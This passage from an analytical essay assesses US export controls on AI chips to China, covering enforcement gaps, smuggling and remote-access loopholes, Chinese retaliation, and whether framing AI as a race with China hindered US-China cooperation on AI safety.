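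Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia said in November 2026 that the diversion claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The Justice Department evidently does not consider the matter settled, and Malaysia is checking whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported hardware on to other countries.

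On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing does not say any diversion took place. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months earlier. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had acted late, and that Trump suggested Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

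The case is weak evidence of diversion for now, but good evidence of slow enforcement, and most of that delay came after Biden left office. But his administration shares responsibility for rules that let a company in Singapore buy chips on this scale without an American licence. The diffusion rule would have changed that, but his administration issued it in his last week in office.

### Late corrections

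High-bandwidth memory is the clearest example of a late correction. Modern versions deliver about 3.35 terabytes of data per second, more than 130 times the rate of the ordinary memory CSIS compares them with. Huawei's best AI chips relied on a Samsung version that Chinese manufacturers had not mastered. BIS did not restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to China until December 2024, 26 months after the first rule. That August, Reuters had reported that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's memory because they expected a ban. If Allen's figure for TSMC is right, Huawei entered 2025 with a large stock of foreign silicon and foreign memory to use with it.

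The tool controls had a gap for just as long. An American company could not ship certain machines from the United States to an advanced Chinese factory, but it could sell the same machines from a plant abroad if no Americans were involved. The December 2024 rule closed that route but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, home to Tokyo Electron and ASML. More than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 came from China, much of it for older machines. American rules forbade servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but the Dutch and Japanese rules were looser.

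Estevez disputes that the allies were treated too leniently. He told The Wire China that the three countries achieved "close to parity" and restricted major repairs, which he thought more important than routine servicing. He was also wary of pressing too hard on a country such as Japan, which hosts the US Seventh Fleet. He opposes the Match Act, a bill in Congress that would apply the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, because compulsion would leave Washington with less to negotiate over. But he also said that some governments were happier when Washington used the rule, because they could then blame the Americans for lost sales. That suggests compulsion would not always have been as damaging as he fears.

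Remote access took the longest to regulate. The 2022 rule restricted the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent one in Malaysia. Estevez considers this a bigger risk than smuggling. In January 2024 Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who train large models, but it did not finish that rule before Biden left office. The diffusion rule set conditions on remote access for companies that wanted large numbers of chips, and it lapsed with the rest of the package. BIS filed its own rule on 16 November 2026, more than four years after the first controls. Biden was president for about 27 months of that time and Trump for about 22.

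The new rule covers data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million points of processing power, measured the same way as in the chip limits, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster that would score some 32 million, so the threshold is low enough to catch serious training. A company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, which would be enough to run models but not to train a large one. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

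### Restraint and retaliation

Sullivan partly answers the charge of slowness by arguing that a "small yard", meaning a narrow set of controls, gave Beijing a reason to hold back. He told The Wire China that his team knew China might retaliate against the chip controls, possibly by withholding rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets for motors and weapons. China's first response, on gallium and germanium, was mild. Sullivan said that when Trump imposed tariffs of 145 per cent in 2025, Trump signalled no restraint, and China retaliated hard.

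Estevez agrees that China restricted rare earths in response to tariffs. He said that if China had wanted to respond to the chip controls that way, it would have done so at the time, although it "certainly learned the playbook of chokepoints" from the United States.

The record after 2023 is more mixed. By December 2024, while Biden was still in office, China had tightened its mineral restrictions and opened an inquiry into an old Nvidia acquisition, which CSIS saw as a shift from restraint to "active countermeasures". In autumn 2025 China widened its rare-earth controls just after Washington announced that majority-owned subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List would face the same restrictions as their parents. The US measure was an export control, not a tariff, but it was a very broad one that Estevez had considered and rejected. The episode is therefore compatible with Sullivan's view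 that China reacts more sharply to sweeping measures.

His argument is strongest for additions to the yard of restricted technologies, such as high-bandwidth memory, where waiting may have earned some goodwill. It is a weak excuse for taking a year to deal with the A800, or for the shortage of inspectors. China already knew that Washington meant to deny it chips like the A100, and enforcing that decision properly would not have added anything to the yard.

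### Four per cent and forty per cent

Sullivan's own figures support the objection that the controls leaked. At Harvard in October 2026, he said that China produces only about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 per cent, according to The Harvard Crimson. He did not explain how he arrived at either number.

The lower figure compares production. If it is a simple count of chips, it overstates China's position, because Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. The higher figure must measure all the chips that Chinese companies can use, including those they rent abroad. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that leaks provide nine times as much compute as China's own factories.

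It is unclear what the 40 per cent is a share of. If Sullivan was still comparing China with Nvidia's output, smuggling and remote access would account for 36 per cent of that output, or about $64 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the half-year to July 2026. The smuggling cases prosecutors have brought since January 2025 come to "billions". So either remote access is enormous or he had a narrower comparison in mind, perhaps the chips available for training frontier models. The figure is best read as a rough judgement by someone who follows the subject closely.

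Even as a rough judgement it is awkward for him, because in March 2026 he told The Wire China that the difference between Chinese and Western access to compute was "night and day". That description fits a gap of 25 to 1 but not one of 2.5 to 1. The figures suggest that restrictions on chipmaking tools have helped to keep Chinese production low, while restrictions on the chips themselves have been much less effective. The figures are for late 2026, when Trump had been president for 21 months and had dropped the diffusion rule without promptly replacing it, but the opening for remote access dates from 2022.

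### What Sullivan concedes

Sullivan admits he did not foresee a rollback of the controls. While in office, he ran an exercise in the White House Situation Room on how an AI race with China might go, with outcomes that included trade wars and actual wars. Every scenario was based on the controls staying in place. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he told The Verge. Soon after leaving government, Estevez and other former officials met at Stanford to review their work on AI and listed a loosening of the controls by Trump among the greatest risks. The controls were Commerce Department rules, so a new administration could change them without asking Congress.

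Sullivan also concedes that, in reducing American dependence on China for rare earths, "we did not move fast enough or ambitiously enough". He told The Wire China that the Biden administration took steps but "didn't get the job done", partly because it was hard to build processing plants elsewhere. He still thinks Trump's team exaggerated the weakness, which encouraged Beijing to exploit it. In May 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of chip design software in response to China's suspension of rare-earth sales, then lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some sales. With more supply from outside China, Washington would have had less need to trade an export control for minerals.

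## The objection that talk of a race weakened cooperation on AI risk

Chip companies and China hawks disagree about how America should stay ahead in AI, but advocates of AI safety object to the goal itself, or at least to the way Sullivan put it. They argue that by seeking "as large of a lead as possible", Washington signaled to Beijing that it meant to hold China down, and to American AI companies that slowing down meant losing. Such signals, they say, make governments less willing to cooperate and companies less willing to spend time on safety. The objection matters only if the two countries could have cooperated more than they did.

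### The critics

Most of these critics object to race framing in general, the description of AI development as a contest that one country must win. Before Sullivan took office, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge University, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether China was racing America to superintelligence at all.

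In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against a proposal, associated with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that democracies should secure a commanding lead in AI and then set the terms for everyone else. Tegmark replied that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, so even the country that built one first would lose control of it. He did not object to competition over AI tools that people can control, so his argument applies to Sullivan's chip policy only where that policy serves a race to superintelligence.

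Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, came closer to addressing that policy in *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Race* (2025). They blamed the US government and the leading American labs for treating AI as a zero-sum contest, and doubted that an advantage in chips would last.

Nathan Labenz raised this objection with Sullivan in a mid-2025 interview for his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, comparing the chip controls to the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor. Japan's leaders believed they had to act soon, before they ran out of fuel, and Labenz wondered whether China's leaders might reason the same way about chips. Sullivan replied that people who make this argument also tend to say the controls don't work, and that the two claims are hard to reconcile. But Labenz wasn't making both claims, because he thought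 the controls would work in the short term. Sullivan's better answer was that a restriction on the most advanced chips is much narrower than a full oil embargo, and that he had seen no sign of Beijing deciding it must go to war over the controls.

### How Beijing and the labs took the policy

Sullivan accepts that China describes the controls as containment and suppression. Chinese officials have since made similar complaints about American policy. In November 2026, when a reporter asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed, exclusive groups in AI, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Such complaints are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, since a government that wanted the chips would complain anyway. But Sullivan's phrase set no upper limit on the lead, and a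 Chinese official could reasonably take it as a plan to keep China down.

Labenz also argued that the case for the controls had changed over time. Their defenders first wanted to keep chips out of advanced weapons, then to stop China from building frontier models, and by 2025 some hoped only that America could run ten times as many AI workers as China. He thought this last aim looked like denying China the ordinary economic benefits of AI, and he asked whether a Chinese citizen might think America was trying to take away their "AI doctor".

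Sullivan said he neither wanted nor expected this. He explained that the same chips have military and civilian uses, and that China's technology companies have deep ties to its armed forces, so Washington cannot enforce a rule that forbids only military use. This is a reasonable defence of the controls, but it partly supports Labenz's point. If officials cannot separate the two uses, they will restrict civilian AI too, even if they don't intend to.

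The effect on American labs is harder to trace to Sullivan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column based partly on private conversations with senior Biden officials, reported that they judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. In public, the administration also pushed for safety, and Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The labs already had strong commercial reasons to hurry, and some used the race in their lobbying. In March 2025 OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws. Sullivan had left office by then, and Trump's officials spoke of winning much more freely than he had.

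### When racers cut safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), built a simple mathematical model of the fear behind this objection. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster that would be equally bad for everyone.

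The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. The model calls this enmity and puts it, too, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 a team does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

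With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, giving an even chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. Halving the enmity lets the leader be completely safe, but so does doubling the lead.

The critics are therefore right that hostility makes a race more dangerous, but in this model a larger lead makes it safer. Sullivan's policy tried to increase the lead and may also have increased the hostility, so its net effect could have been to make the race safer or more dangerous. Adding teams can also increase the danger in the model, which matters because American labs race one another as well as China. A chip rule can put them all further ahead of Chinese companies without giving any of them a larger lead over its American rivals.

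### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The model does not include negotiation, so it cannot show whether the two governments missed a chance to agree. They had no official talks on AI risk before the controls, and other disputes repeatedly interrupted their diplomacy. The Wire China lists House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 and the Chinese spy balloon that the United States shot down in February 2023.

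When relations improved, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of Sullivan's staff and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. American officials had told reporters that their restrictions on technology were not up for negotiation. In Geneva they raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation protested against the restrictions. Sullivan was right when he told Labenz that his administration had "inaugurated an AI risk dialogue with China", but the two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

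The main result came in Peru on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan told The Wire China that this was the first time leaders of the two countries had addressed AI risk "in a concrete application". He also called it "the lowest of low hanging fruit" and said it had taken a year to persuade Beijing. The statement provides no means of verification, and it does not cover AI in the warning systems that would inform such a decision.

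The year of delay does not show which of two opposite explanations is right. One is that China was itself reluctant. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment, and China would have given up little by joining them. China is secretive about its nuclear forces, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over weapons sales to Taiwan, a dispute unrelated to chips. The critics can answer that a government which believes America is trying to contain it will hold back even small concessions, or save them to trade for something. China's protest in Geneva supports this view.

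The timing of the rules provides a rough test. If tighter controls made Beijing refuse to cooperate, there should have been few agreements around the dates when Washington tightened the controls.

| Chip restriction | Nearby diplomacy |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Biden and Xi met in November and agreed to resume climate talks, but not to start talks on AI |
| 17 October 2023 | China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety two weeks later, and Xi agreed to AI talks two weeks after that |
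| 2 December 2024 | Biden and Xi had made the nuclear statement 16 days earlier |
| January 2025 | None before Biden left office a week later |
| 16 November 2026 | Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI three days later |

Tighter controls did not stop China from signing general declarations, but they may have prevented more demanding agreements, such as joint testing of dangerous models or limits on training. The critics' case now rests mainly on that possibility. Nobody has shown that Beijing would have accepted such terms if Washington had not restricted chips.

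### The 2026 dialogue

Trump and Xi went further on paper at a summit in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. Two days later, China's foreign ministry called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for developing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

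The summit is some evidence against the view that race talk prevents cooperation, because it produced an agreement even though Trump had said that the main thing in AI was to beat China. He had also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Xi said that AI must develop under human control. But the agreement followed Trump's decision to sell China the H200 chip, so critics of the controls can argue that Beijing responded to the softer policy and ignored the language.

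The November chip rule then strained the new arrangement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, a week before the leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI and set up a direct line for serious incidents. The administration issued the rule on 16 November. The Treasury had helped to write it, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), so Bessent's department was helping to restrict China's compute while he prepared to talk about shared risks. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reported that Beijing called the rule "economic coercion" that ran counter to the two countries' understandings. Beijing also promised "necessary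 measures", according to Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026).

The leaders met anyway, on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that competition for supremacy in AI would not affect this (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is broader than the 2024 statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of a "major military operation", which would be very different commitments. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

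So high-level diplomacy on AI continued after the chip rule. It is less certain that the dialogue and the incident channel did, because Bessent did not say in his account of the summit that the dialogue had met or that the channel was working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Sullivan's replies

Sullivan has never accepted that the United States must choose between leading in AI and cooperating with China. Three days before he left office in January 2025, he told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. He also said that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, much as countries had done for nuclear weapons. The Axios columnists concluded that there would be no single winner, while Sullivan emphasized staying ahead and talking with China at the same time.

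In the interview with Labenz a few months later, Sullivan sorted the effects of AI into security, economics, society and existential questions, and said that the last were "too imponderable at the moment". Labenz said that he took the existential questions more seriously. Sullivan replied that he did take them seriously but felt better equipped to deal with nearer risks such as cyberattacks and lost jobs. He argued that working on those would build the "muscles" to handle the larger dangers. Labenz pointed out that this depends on having enough time. If very powerful AI arrives in two or three years, governments may still be working on the easier problems.

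Labenz then asked whether stability would require both countries to stop pursuing strategic dominance. Sullivan preferred to leave that ambiguous, but said no other country should have AI so far beyond America's that it could put Americans at risk and leave them helpless. Chinese leaders have the same reason to fear an unlimited American lead. Sullivan had described managed competition as a world in which neither side simply wins, yet in the same conversation he said of the most powerful AI, "I would like to see the United States win that race."

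By the spring of 2026 he was criticising the race metaphor himself. In *The Tech High Ground*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan (2026) wrote that picturing the contest as a race to a finish line was "misleading and counterproductive", because it has no end date. His reason differed from the critics'. He thought Americans were concentrating too much on being first to a breakthrough, and wanted a longer contest in which they also competed in manufacturing, deployment and control of supplies.

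The essay gives safety a larger place. Sullivan warned that competition without regard for risk could lead to dangerous proliferation or loss of control, and called for standard tests of AI systems before release. He also wrote that people who think safety holds America back "have it backward", because companies and officials adopt technology faster when they trust it. That may be true of customers choosing a product, but it does not remove the incentive in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where a developer saves time by skipping precautions before anyone can use its system.

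Sullivan went further at Harvard in October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that "perhaps the most important race of them all" was avoiding a race to the bottom, in which each country is so intent on beating the other that neither takes the necessary safety steps. He did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", or coordinating how fast the most capable models advance, but he expected some diplomacy to become unavoidable. He also rejected Senator Ted Cruz's argument that if there are killer robots, they should be American, saying he saw no difference between American and Chinese ones.

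Sullivan's emphasis has changed a good deal since 2025, when he put existential questions last on his list, but his policy has changed much less. He still wants to deny China advanced chips, and in January 2026 he and Feldman argued for the tightest controls in the case where superintelligence is achievable and the dangers are greatest. His later statements offer little to critics who think the pursuit of a lead is itself the problem.

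### Does a lead bring leverage?

Sullivan tries to reconcile his two aims by arguing that as America's technological capacity grows, it will have "more leverage to secure agreements on risk management". His essay offers little evidence for this. It cites the nuclear statement and the 2024 renewal of a science and technology agreement as examples of cooperation, but does not show that American strength produced either. The United States spent a year persuading Beijing to accept the nuclear statement, the easiest item on the list, even though it had a large advantage in compute throughout.

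In the interview with Labenz, Sullivan compared managed competition to US-Soviet arms control, and that history is mixed. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences supports Sullivan better. Richard Nixon's administration had argued that building a missile defence system would give it something to bargain with, and it did, but Nixon had to accept limits on the American system too.

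Biden's officials ruled out that kind of trade when they declined to negotiate over export controls in Geneva. In his essay, Sullivan calls relaxing the controls a voluntary surrender of a decisive advantage, and he names none that he would lift in return for an agreement on safety. The 2025 trade of chip design software for rare earths showed that Beijing values such concessions, but that trade included no agreement on safety.

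A lead could also bring about cooperation without a trade, if the country that is behind wants to slow a race it expects to lose. But Sullivan himself judged in October 2026 that China, about six months behind, was not ready to agree on pacing. He could reply that six months is too short a lead to worry Beijing. His argument would then require a much longer lead, and the critics would expect Beijing to trust Washington even less while America built it.
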